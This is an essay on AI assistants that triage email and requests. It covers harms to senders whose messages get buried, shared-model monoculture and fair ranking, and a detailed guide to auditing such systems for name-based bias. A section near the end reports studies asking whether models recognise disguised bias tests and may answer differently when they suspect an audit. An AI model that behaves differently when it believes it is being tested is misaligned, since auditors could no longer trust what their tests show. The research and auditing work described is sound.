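People ignored some of their mail long before software sorted it, so many complaints about triage assistants are really about scarce time. But delegating attention to a machine creates new problems.

### Silence that could mean anything

Amina never agreed to let a model sort her request for help, and she may not know that one did. If nobody has answered by Thursday, she can't tell whether three people read her message and decided not to help or nobody saw it. She should look for help elsewhere if they refused, but if nobody saw the message, she should write again, perhaps with the eviction date in the subject line. If she wrongly assumes they refused, she may give up on an office that would have helped her.

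I think people can have an AI triage their messages without the senders' consent, just as they can have a secretary do it. Nobody needs a stranger's permission to organise their own mail, and explaining every unanswered message would use up the time that triage saves. But I think senders can still complain about the uncertainty. People have a rough idea of how other people neglect mail, so they know that a second letter or a call to the receptionist may help. They don't know how a model will treat a second message, which might move them up the list or get them marked as a nuisance.

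### Mistakes the user never sees

The user can see when an assistant raises a trivial message, but not when it buries an important one. This can make a worse assistant look better. Suppose 12 of the day's 40 messages deserve attention. One assistant shows the user 10 messages, including 9 of those 12, and buries the other 3. A second assistant shows 15 messages, including all 12. To the user, the first looks 90% accurate and the second 80%, so the user may well prefer the first. If the software also learns from what the user opens, it may count the 3 buried messages as unwanted.

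An assistant's mistakes about messages from strangers tend to last longer than its mistakes about well-connected senders. The user can still search for a message the assistant passed over, and a sender with something important to say can write again or phone. These remedies work well for a boss or a sister, who has the user's number and will complain, but badly for a stranger.

Delegation also gives everyone involved somebody else to blame, as Siegler's joke about his agents suggests. If Rosa's landlord never sees her message about the boiler, he can blame the assistant, the company that sold it can blame the landlord's settings, and the model's developer can blame the company's prompt. AlDahoul and colleagues cite research finding that delegating to machines can make people feel less responsible and behave less honestly.

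The landlord is still responsible, even if he feels less so. He owed Rosa a working boiler before he installed the assistant, and he chose to stop reading her messages. Responsibility is harder to assign when no single user causes the harm. If a model ranks people with certain names slightly lower in a million inboxes, each user misses a message or two at most, and none of them could notice the pattern. Only the developer or operator can find it, so they should bear most of the responsibility for doing so.

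### One model in many inboxes

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar software. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) describes a common worry that an applicant whom the shared algorithm rates poorly could be locked out of a whole market. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, calls the result outcome homogenization, meaning that the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker.

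Suppose 100 people each write to the same ten advice charities, and each charity has time to read 25 of the messages. If the charities choose independently and at random, the chance that none of them reads a particular message is

$$(1-0.25)^{10}\approx 0.056$$

If they all use the same ranking, they all read the same 25 messages.

| | Independent choices | One shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of charities that read a message | 2.5 | 2.5 |
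| Senders whom nobody reads | about 6 | 75 |
| Senders whom all ten read | almost certainly none | 25 |

Sharing a model has a similar effect on mistakes. Suppose ten charities each use an assistant that has a 20% chance of burying a message it should have shown. If the assistants' errors are independent, all ten would bury the same message in about one in 10 million cases. If the assistants are copies of a model that always gives the same answer, all ten would bury it in 20% of cases. On average, two charities miss the message either way, but with shared errors a sender can't improve her chances of reaching someone by writing to more charities.

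Real models fall between these extremes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate real résumés, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the rejections were errors. But models do share many errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not bring more variety.

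*Monocultural Biases* counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of ten models usually preferred a rival. Later training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%, seemingly mainly for a good reason, as the finished models agreed more about who was qualified. But exclusion rates for different combinations of race, gender and age ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. Age mattered most, with the models excluding 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones.

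The best evidence from real decisions is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study of about 4 million job applications screened by pymetrics, a company whose software scored applicants on online games. The software rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If the decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would have been rejected for all four, but 10% were. Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten.

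Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with Kline and colleagues' experiment on large employers, in which rejections looked independent. But that experiment used invented applicants designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would collect more rejections than chance predicts even if every employer used different software. The pymetrics data include no separate measure of ability, so we can't tell how much of the excess comes from these differences.

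Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, give the best reply to the whole objection. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Once the first firm has hired the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up. They also doubt that having a human read your application is worth much if you don't get the job, and they suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect in one shared algorithm than in many different ones.

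This reply works for jobs because a person who takes one leaves the queue. It works less well for attention. In the charity example, a person stays in the queue after the first charity reads her message, so the other nine read it too. If each charity had a single flat to give away, ten households would get one under either system. But if the charities mainly give advice, a shared ranking wastes attention as well as concentrating it, because the tenth charity to read a person's message adds little and could do much more good by reading one that no other charity has read.

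Personal inboxes are partly protected because each assistant's decisions also depend on whom its user knows. Ten assistants running the same model will therefore reach different decisions about many senders, but they have much less reason to differ about a stranger to all ten users.

### Two nearly equal requests

Even a perfectly accurate ranking can distribute attention very unevenly. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine six applicants for a programming job. The three men are relevant to 80%, 79% and 78% of employers, and the three women to 77%, 76% and 75%. The applicants appear in that order, and the attention that position j receives is

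$$\frac{1}{\log_2(1+j)}$$

The first applicant therefore gets 1 unit of attention, the second 0.63 and the sixth 0.36. The men average 0.71 and the women 0.39, so a gap of three percentage points in relevance costs the women 45% of the attention that the men get. (Singh and Joachims put the loss at 30%, but their formula gives 45%.)

An inbox can be harsher still. Suppose two tenants report leaks, the assistant scores them 80 and 79 for urgency, and the caseworker has time for one. The first tenant gets all the attention and the second gets none. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, propose that attention (a) should be proportional to relevance (r):

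$$\frac{a_1}{r_1}=\frac{a_2}{r_2}$$

A single ranking is unlikely to achieve this, so they add up attention and relevance over several rankings and move people who have had too little attention higher in later ones. They also limit how far each new ranking may depart from the best order. If the two tenants reported similar leaks 159 times, the first tenant would be ranked top 80 times and the second 79 times. On average, the caseworker would handle a report only half a point less urgent than the most urgent one.

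If each tenant writes only once, a lottery with the same odds would give the second tenant a 49.7% chance. The philosopher John Broome, whose view Hedden and Raghavan discuss, would use a lottery even when claims to something indivisible are not quite equal, so that the person with the slightly weaker claim gets some chance. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that fairness may instead require giving the indivisible thing to whoever has the strongest claim. But a model might score the same two leaks 79 and 80 on a second run, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one claim is stronger. A lottery between near-ties therefore seems fair on either view. Across the whole inbox, though, a lottery could put a dripping tap ahead of a gas leak, which is a good reason not to apply proportionality that widely.

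Other parts of the theory also apply poorly to inboxes. Moving someone up the next ranking can compensate a hotel or a driver who appears in thousands of searches, and perhaps a customer who writes to a help desk every week, but it doesn't help Amina if she has lost her flat by then.

Attention declines gradually down a page of search results because search engines serve many people, some of whom look further than others. Under Singh and Joachims' formula, the 11th message would get about 96% as much attention as the 10th, but if the user stops reading after ten, the 11th gets none. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) questions whether researchers can always reliably estimate how much attention each position receives, even in ordinary rankings. Attention would be harder to measure in a morning summary that mentions six messages in one sentence.

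The most serious problem is where the relevance scores come from. Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, note that platforms usually can't observe what people deserve, so they have to use proxy scores. Biega and colleagues' method measures what each person deserves by the system's predicted relevance. If a model underrates Amina's message because of her name, the method will give her too little attention. For rankings that may be biased, Biega and colleagues suggest giving everyone equal attention, but a user with 40 messages, half of them newsletters, can't sensibly do that.

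### Loyalty to the user and fairness to senders

For decades, designers of search systems have mostly followed the principle that the best order is the one most useful to the person searching. Singh and Joachims question whether this principle is still appropriate when the items being ranked are people, and argue that a ranking system has responsibilities to them as well as to its users.

The older principle makes good sense for a personal inbox. Tom may put his friends first, and he would be right to stop trusting an assistant that overruled him because it judged strangers' needs to be greater. Similarly, we don't expect a lawyer to give everyone else's interests the same weight as a client's.

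An argument by Kathleen Creel, from unpublished work that Hedden and Raghavan describe, supports the senders. She draws on contractualism, the view that an arrangement is wrong if someone affected by it could reasonably reject it. She argues that people whom every employer's software screens out could reasonably reject that system if a cheap and workable alternative would exclude fewer people, rather than just different ones. She prefers that each employer make its screening partly random.

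How well this argument applies to an inbox depends on who the user is. Suppose an assistant hides 30 messages a day. Showing the user one of them at random would take about a minute of the user's time and give each hidden message a 1-in-30 chance of being read. A claimant could reasonably expect a housing office to spend that minute, because its staff are there to help claimants, but she has a much weaker claim to a minute of Tom's time.

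In practice, an assistant's loyalty to its user conflicts with fairness to senders less often than it might seem. A housing office's job is to treat claimants impartially, so an assistant that favours some of them is also disloyal to the office. A private user, too, would have wanted to see many of the messages that an assistant wrongly buries. The conflict arises when the user wants something unfair, as when a landlord tells his assistant to hide repair requests sent by tenants who have complained about him. A human secretary could refuse, or quietly tell the tenants to phone.

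I think the best dividing line is what the user already owes the sender. The landlord owes his tenants repairs, and loyalty to him doesn't include helping him avoid those repairs. Tom owes most strangers very little, so his assistant should generally follow his wishes, even ungenerous ones.

### Does a human reviewer solve the problem?

Operators often answer concerns about bias by saying that the software only recommends and a person decides. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how well human decision-makers guard against biased recommendations. They had 528 people in the US screen résumés for 16 occupations, and analysed 1,526 decisions. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who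 picked only qualified candidates therefore had to take two from one group and one from the other.

Participants made their first choice alone and then saw recommendations from a simulated AI system whose bias the researchers controlled. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
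| Even-handed | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People who showed no overall preference when they chose alone copied a moderate bias in the AI's recommendations almost exactly. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that some people may have noticed severe bias, but not enough to cancel it. Even among those who called the AI's recommendations poor, severe bias against White candidates lowered the chance of favouring them for high-status jobs by about 45 percentage points. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations before screening candidates seemed to make people about 13% more likely to choose those who didn't fit the stereotype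 for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

It was reasonable for participants to use the AI's recommendation to break a tie, because the four qualified candidates were nearly interchangeable and the AI never recommended the unqualified one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would accept a biased system's recommendation over an obviously better candidate. Participants were also paid volunteers with no stake in who got the job. But names influence models most in close calls, so a reviewer who accepts the recommendation whenever candidates seem equal will pass on most of that bias. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short for this reason.

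Human review is likely to be weaker still in an inbox. Wilson and colleagues' participants could read every résumé, including those the AI had passed over. Someone who reads only a morning summary doesn't see the messages the assistant left out, so they can only reject ones it selected. Human review helps most when the reviewer sees the original messages and forms a view before seeing the assistant's.

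### The case for delegation

Without a triage assistant, people rarely read everything they receive. The positions in the pymetrics data attracted an average of 2,404 applications each, which would take a recruiter a full working week to read at a minute per application. Most recruiters would read only some of them, perhaps choosing by order of arrival or by a familiar university, and the applicants they skipped would never know either. The researchers who received requests for articles and data ignored most of them without using a triage assistant.

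A model can read all 2,404 applications without tiring, though a long list in one prompt can still distort its judgement. It can also find the eviction date in the ninth paragraph of a letter, or in a letter written in a language that nobody in the office speaks. For a stranger with a serious problem and no connections, an imperfect model may well be better than a tired person who stops reading before reaching the key detail.

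Researchers can also test a model in ways that no recruiter would tolerate, and so learn things they could not learn from recruiters. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run the results of 939 applicants through 495 of its models to simulate what would have happened if the applicants had applied much more widely. Every applicant would have received at least 52 recommendations, although many real applicants had received none. The simulation also showed that people might need to apply for 25 positions to be nearly certain of one recommendation, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

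Delegation can also free up attention. AlDahoul and colleagues cite a six-month experiment in 66 firms in which access to a generative AI tool saved workers about two hours a week on email. If workers chose to use that time for more replies, at three minutes each, they could answer about 40 more people a week.

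## How can a triage system be audited?

A tester can run the same inbox through an assistant thousands of times, changing one name each time, which nobody could do with a human secretary. But small choices in the test's design can hide a preference or make one appear where none exists.

Suppose a letting agency receives 40 emails a day from tenants, but its staff have time to read only ten, and an AI assistant decides the order. The owner wants to know whether Lakisha Washington's emails get the same treatment as Emily Walsh's.

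### Defining the decision and writing the messages

The tester first chooses one outcome that matters to tenants, which here is whether an email reaches the top ten. For an assistant that writes a morning briefing, it could be whether the briefing mentions the email. The test should use the agency's own instructions, model version and settings, because any of these could change the result.

The next step is to write base messages, which are requests without a name or any other cue. Most should be close to the cut-off, where names tend to have the largest effect. A few clear emergencies are also worth including, because letting a name push a gas leak out of the top ten would be a much more serious fault.

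*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tests how models respond to appeals for money. Lukk wrote 75 templates by hand to keep a language model's habits out of the test, and checked them against about 1.3 million real crowdfunding campaigns for length and typical causes of need. The letting agency can more easily use its own old emails, after removing the details that identify tenants.

### Choosing cues and checking that they work

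An audit that uses names to signal race needs several names for each group. If it used only one and Lakisha did worse than Emily, the cause could be something specific to either name. Lukk took 40 pairs of first and last names from a published database of tested names, with five pairs for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders.

The results of an audit that varies only names apply only to names, however many it uses. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) had three models give medical, salary and legal advice, and signalled the user's race in four ways: a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation with the model, or a plain statement such as "User is a Black male". In eight of the nine combinations of model and advice type, at least one cue showed a clear advantage for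 Black users while another showed a clear disadvantage. An auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial gap 32% of the time.

One reason a test may find no gap is that the model didn't notice the cue. Tonneau and colleagues asked each model to guess the user's race from the same prompts, with "Unknown" as an option. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from a plain statement, but only 9–36% of the time from names, depending on the list, and 10% of the time from dialect. Gaebler and colleagues ran a similar check on their altered teaching applications, and the models' answers usually matched the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time. The two checks aren't directly comparable, because a model that thinks a user is probably Black could still reasonably answer "Unknown". But a tester who finds no gap should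 check whether the model picked up the cue.

A cue can also change a model's answers without the model guessing anyone's race. OLMo 2, one of the three models, never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its answers differed more between dialect and standard English than the other two models' did. The difference may come from the writing itself, because dialect changes the grammar and length of sentences as well as giving clues about who wrote them.

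The letting agency should therefore test names and dialect separately and report both results, because pooling them could cancel out two real preferences. It should also try more than one prompt and more than two groups. *Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (Huang, Shamim and colleagues, 2026) found that comparing only men and women under a single prompt led to misleading conclusions about six models.

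### Building the inboxes

An audit can be transparent or disguised, depending on how easily the model can detect that only a group cue varies. An audit that gives the model one complaint four times under four names is transparent. An audit is easier to disguise in an inbox. The tester puts an email from Emily about the boiler among 39 ordinary emails, runs the assistant, then changes only the name to Lakisha and runs it again. Each prompt contains only one version of the email, so neither looks like a comparison of names.

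Both versions of the email must appear at the same position in the list, or the test will partly measure position bias. The tester should also repeat the comparison with the email near the top, middle and bottom of the list, since a name might matter only in positions the model attends to less.

A test of four groups in the same inbox needs a more careful arrangement. Lukk used a layout called a Graeco-Latin square, which works like this for four tenants' emails:

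| | Listed 1st | Listed 2nd | Listed 3rd | Listed 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox 1 | Boiler, White name | Leak, Black name | Lock, Hispanic name | Mould, Asian name |
| Inbox 2 | Leak, Hispanic name | Boiler, Asian name | Mould, White name | Lock, Black name |
| Inbox 3 | Lock, Asian name | Mould, Hispanic name | Boiler, Black name | Leak, White name |
| Inbox 4 | Mould, Black name | Lock, White name | Leak, Asian name | Boiler, Hispanic name |

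Across the four inboxes, each group of names is paired with each problem once and appears in each position once, and each problem appears once in each position. If Black names still rank lower on average over many such sets of four inboxes, neither the problems nor the order of the list can explain the difference.

### How much would the answers change anyway?

Two emails that differ only in a name can get different results even if the name had no influence, because an assistant's decisions can vary on identical input. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a medical assistant based on Claude Haiku 4.5 ten times on each of 16 invented patients, without changing anything. On average, two runs on the same patient differed on a given decision 8.7% of the time, a rate they call the instability floor. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9%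 for urging caution with a controlled drug, perhaps because the instructions gave no criteria for urging caution. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

It is tempting to subtract the floor from the share of discordant pairs and call the rest bias, but this badly underestimates small preferences. For one email, the expected share of discordant pairs is

$$d=\frac{f_1+f_2}{2}+\delta^2$$

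where f₁ and f₂ are the floors under the two names and δ is the difference in the email's chance of reaching the top ten. Suppose the chance is 50% for Emily and 40% for Lakisha. Two runs with Emily's name disagree 50% of the time and two with Lakisha's 48%, so the average floor is 49%. With one run of each, the expected share of discordant pairs is 50%. A ten-point preference has added a single point.

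Which name those pairs favor is much more informative. In 30% of all pairs (0.5 × 0.6), only Emily reaches the top ten, and in 20% (0.5 × 0.4), only Lakisha does. The tester should therefore compare those two figures and use the floor mainly to decide how many pairs to run.

Harmless rewording can also change a model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. They also re-examined the experiment that compared models with medical students. After they allowed for the effect of harmless rewording, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect of gender or writing style, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5% level. This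 weakens the experiment's evidence that models overreact to tone. The same method did find a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies, so it can still detect bias.

The agency can add a similar control by replacing the name Emily Walsh with another typically White name. If that changes the top ten as often as swapping in Lakisha does, and neither swap consistently favors one name, the model is reacting to small edits rather than race.

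Some testers avoid noise by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words, to zero. Three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer then gave consistent answers, but a model on a company's servers still gave inconsistent answers 2.3% of the time. A temperature of zero also changes what the test measures. If a name lowers an email's chance of being flagged from 51% to 49%, the effect is tiny at normal settings, but at temperature zero the model could flag the email every time under one name and never under the other. The audit should use the same setting as the agency.

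### Fixing the test in advance

Before collecting results, the tester should write down the main outcome, the groups to compare and the number of pairs. Otherwise the tester could easily try several measures and report only the one that shows a gap.

The number of pairs depends on the smallest gap worth finding and on how often pairs are discordant. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% significance level, the tester needs roughly

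$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,p_d}{g^2}\approx\frac{7.85\,p_d}{g^2}$$

where p_d is the share of discordant pairs and g is the gap, both as fractions. In Gao and colleagues' hiring test, 5.81% of GPT-3.5-turbo's pairs were discordant. At that rate, detecting a one-point gap takes about 4,560 pairs (7.85 × 0.0581 ÷ 0.01²), or 9,120 runs of the inbox. A two-point gap takes only a quarter as many. Less consistent models need more pairs. Llama-3.1-8B had 15.2% discordant pairs in the same test, so a one-point gap would take about 11,900.

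This formula treats every pair as independent, which they aren't if the tester reuses the same few emails. Suppose the agency makes 4,560 pairs from 20 base messages, so each message appears in 228 pairs. If the results for pairs from the same message have a correlation of just 0.01, the effective number of pairs is

$$\frac{4560}{1+(228-1)\times 0.01}\approx 1400$$

Writing more base messages therefore often helps more than running extra pairs. Bellibatlu and colleagues' first attempt, with four patients, gave a floor of 13.6%, compared with 8.7% for 16 patients.

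An audit that makes many comparisons also needs a correction for chance. With 36 comparisons and no real differences, about two will look significant at the 5% level. A common remedy, the Benjamini-Hochberg method, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i}{m}\times 0.05$$

It counts that result and all those before it as significant. With 36 comparisons, a single standout result needs a p-value below about 0.0014.

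The audit plan should also cover how to count refusals. In AlDahoul and colleagues' experiment, Claude sometimes declined to choose between the researchers. It chose the one from the Global South 80.5% of the time if refusals are left out, and 78.2% if they count as choices against the South. That 2.3-point difference hardly affects the experiment's conclusion, but it would matter in an audit looking for a one-point gap.

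### Analysing the pairs

The tester can then apply McNemar's test to the discordant pairs. In GPT-3.5-turbo's hiring results, White names led by 510 in 1,396 discordant pairs, which gives (510 − 1)² ÷ 1,396, or about 186. That rules out chance, but it doesn't measure how large the preference is, because the statistic also depends on the number of pairs. With a tenth as many pairs in the same proportions, it would be about 18. The size of the preference is the gap of 2.12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.82 to 2.43. Gao and colleagues made four pairs from each job advertisement, so they calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling whole advertisements. Treating all the pairs as independent gives the same interval, so the grouping made little difference here.

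When there are few discordant pairs, the tester should use an exact version of the test, which treats each pair as a fair coin toss. With four pairs, even a 4 to 0 split gives a p-value of 0.125. With 25, the split has to be at least 18 to 7 to reach significance.

### The impact ratio and measures of rank

Employers and regulators often use a simpler measure, the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

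Under a US rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, a ratio of 80% or lower is a warning sign, but a higher ratio doesn't rule out bias. GPT-3.5-turbo approved about 92% of White-named candidates and 90% of Black-named ones, a ratio of about 98%, so it would pass easily even though its preference was highly statistically significant. The ratio is still better than the gap in percentage points at showing how much a group loses when attention is scarce. If an assistant shows the user 30% of one group's emails and 20% of another's, the gap is only 10 points, but the ratio is 67%.

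Auditors can calculate the ratio from real emails or applications, but the groups may then differ in more than their names. When Gaebler and colleagues calculated it for real teaching applicants, the model gave its top score of 5 more often to Black and Hispanic applicants than to White ones. With a cutoff of 4, White applicants passed more often, and with a cutoff of 3 there was almost no difference. The samples were too small to conclude much from any of these gaps. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, which describes a later version of the study with 11 models, also calls the ratios too imprecise for strong conclusions.

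Still, the ratio can reveal a problem that a name swap does not. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the applications, and the ratios barely changed. The models could often infer race and gender from what remained. A system that hides names before ranking will pass any test that swaps only names, even if it penalises people for how they write.

For a ranked inbox, there are two useful measures. If r is an email's rank under each name and n is the number of pairs, the mean rank gap is

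$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i^{\text{Lakisha}}-r_i^{\text{Emily}}\right)$$

and the top-ten gap is the share of Emily's emails that reach the top ten minus the share of Lakisha's. Suppose the assistant always moves an email from 30th to 35th when Lakisha sends it. The mean rank gap is five places, but the staff would not have read the email that day under either name. If it moves the email from 10th to 11th, the mean rank gap is only one place, yet Lakisha loses her chance of a reply that day. The agency should therefore use the top-ten gap as its main result. The mean rank gap can reveal a preference that would start to matter if staff had time for fewer or more emails.

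### Reporting what the audit could have missed

Failing to find a gap means little unless the report says how large a gap the test could have found. Rearranging the sample-size formula gives the smallest gap that the test had an 80% chance of detecting:

$$g_{\min}\approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{p_d}{n}}$$

With 200 pairs, of which 5.8% are discordant, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is about 4.8 percentage points. An agency that ran such a test and found no preference could not conclude that the assistant treats tenants equally, because the test would probably miss even a three-point preference.

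A claim that any gap is too small to matter needs an equivalence test. The tester chooses the largest acceptable gap in advance, then checks that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that limit in both directions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports that 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings on one set of 50 cases passed this test, with a limit of a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. But one of its experiments couldn't exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended strong opioids.

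### When the format changes the verdict

Lukk's FairFund-Bench tested whether disagreements about bias come from how researchers ask the question. It gave 14 models requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests together, or divided $10,000 among them.

The models slightly favoured minorities when they rated requests one at a time. Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 and Asian claimants 0.05. But when the models ranked requests together, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than White ones, or one place lower in every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places lower, which could be chance, and Black claimants were level with White ones. An auditor could therefore report a small bias for or against Asian claimants, depending on whether the models rated requests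 or ranked them.

Disguise mattered more when the models divided money. The table shows the average gap in dollars between requests.

| What differed | Gap |
|---|---|
| Race, transparent test | $36 |
| Race, disguised test | $121 |
| Gender, transparent test | $25 |
| Gender, disguised test | $102 |
| Outside cause (such as a layoff) compared with the person's own choice | $469 |
| Own choice compared with a stigmatised cause (such as drinking) | $691 |
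| Stigmatised cause, with and without steps to recover | $795 |

In the transparent tests, most models gave everyone the same amount, so anyone who relies on such a test could easily miss a preference. But the rise from $36 to $121 may exaggerate the difference. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so random differences raise the average instead of cancelling out, and they can be larger when the requests tell different stories. A placebo test that attached several names from the same group to different stories would have shown how much of the $121 was noise, but none of the benchmark's seven kinds of prompt did this.

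The effects of the stated cause are much harder to attribute to noise, and they appeared across models and tasks. They matter for triage because a model may rank someone lower for an honest explanation. A tenant who writes that she lost her job because of drinking could rank below one who was laid off, even if both face eviction on Friday. A charity might defend that preference, but it would be hard for a housing office that ranks by urgency to justify.

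### A second audit finds much less

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also appears in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, using the same 40 name pairs as Lukk. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

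Black job applicants still scored 0.047 points higher than White ones in ratings, about half of Lukk's figure, and the uncorrected confidence interval just excluded zero. Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear gap in rankings. After adding more data on hiring, they could rule out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 places, which is below their chosen margin of 0.067. But 0.067 was Lukk's figure for Asian claimants, and Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. The tests could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.13 places in lending and 0.23 in triage, so they could have missed a penalty of the size Lukk found.

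To check that their method could detect a preference, they added artificial ones to the triage rankings. The method measured an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It measured a gap of 0.10 as 0.08 and one of 0.05 as 0.03, but could not distinguish either from zero. Every audit should include this control, because it takes little work and shows whether a finding of no preference is informative. The letting agency could do it by moving Lakisha's emails down in a known share of the saved results and rerunning the analysis.

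Candidates' positions in the list appeared to affect their ranking at least as much as their group did. Being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest difference between groups was 0.049 standard deviations, but these estimates are too uncertain to show that position mattered more. These lists had only four candidates, and position bias can be stronger in longer ones.

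Vohra and Ravikiran also caught a mistake of their own. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White ones. But their schedule had accidentally paired the Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those paired with White names. The gap disappeared when they compared the same applications. The letting agency could make the same mistake by pairing Lakisha's name more often with dripping taps and Emily's with broken boilers.

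The two audits conflict less than their headlines suggest. Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's own appeals on their five models and found gaps in the same directions as Lukk's, though neither was distinguishable from zero. They also let models rank candidates equally, and suggest that forcing an order may have produced part of the original reversal. This matters for an inbox because people's messages must end up in some order. If the software breaks ties by arrival time, allowing ties in the audit is realistic, but if the model must give a complete order, the audit should require one too.

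Lukk's evidence for a reversal is therefore weak outside charity appeals. The effect of the stated cause still stands, since Vohra and Ravikiran did not test it. Their results make a large preference based on names unlikely in these five models and tasks, but they don't cover dialect, long inboxes or an operator's instructions.

### Do models recognise the test?

Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits in the transparent tests. The models may have recognised an audit, the prompts may have resembled bias tests in their training data, or the models may have given equal amounts to people with equal needs. The models rarely split the money equally when the causes of need differed, which is consistent with all three explanations.

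Vohra and Ravikiran tried to separate these explanations by giving models four copies of an application that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models ranked all four equally every time, just as they did when only race varied. This makes it more plausible that the models had no racial preference, because they are unlikely to hide a preference about hobbies. But when Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models the hobby and neighbourhood prompts again and asked what the prompts were for, the models called 89% of them fairness or bias tests, the same share as for the prompts about race. The models may therefore have ranked the applications equally in both cases because they recognized a test.

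Whether models appear to recognize a disguised test also depends on how researchers ask them. When a multiple-choice question listed "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as an option, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised tests and 74% of the placebos, which contained no comparison between groups. When they answered in their own words, they described only 2% of the disguised tests and 5% of the placebos this way. Listing the option seems to have prompted the models to choose it, but the open question may miss suspicions that a model doesn't mention.

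None of this shows that recognition changed a ranking, because a model's later account of a prompt may have little to do with how it produced the first answer. Still, it would be safer for the letting agency to swap one name between two otherwise ordinary inboxes than to use prompts in which the same email appears under several names. Real past emails would also disguise the test better than invented ones.

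### Auditing the products people use

Testing a model through its developer's programming interface can miss what the finished product adds, such as filters, a record of past contacts or hidden instructions. Harvey and colleagues' test of Amazon's shopping assistant shows that outsiders can audit a live product. But a web search and a news search in early December 2026 found no published audit of how sender names affect an inbox assistant that people use, such as Gmail's AI Inbox.

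Test accounts are the most direct way to audit a triage system. Unlike the experiments on legislators, they don't take up real recipients' time. A tester could open 20 accounts in ten matched pairs and give both accounts in a pair the same contacts and past emails. One account would receive the boiler complaint from Emily and the other from Lakisha, and the names would be swapped for the next message. Ten test emails per account per day would produce 100 pairs a day, so detecting a one-point gap would take about 46 days at the earlier rate of discordance. Some pairs should use the same name in both accounts, to measure how often the product treats identical emails differently.

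The provider may update the product during those 46 days, or forbid invented accounts. A spam filter may react to the age of the sender's address or to many similar emails, so the tester has to match the addresses by age and vary the wording between pairs. Recording each stage separately also helps, because AI Inbox ignores emails outside Gmail's "Primary" tab. If Lakisha's complaint goes missing, the older filter may be responsible rather than the language model. The method's biggest weakness is that an invented account has no real relationships, which these products rely on heavily.

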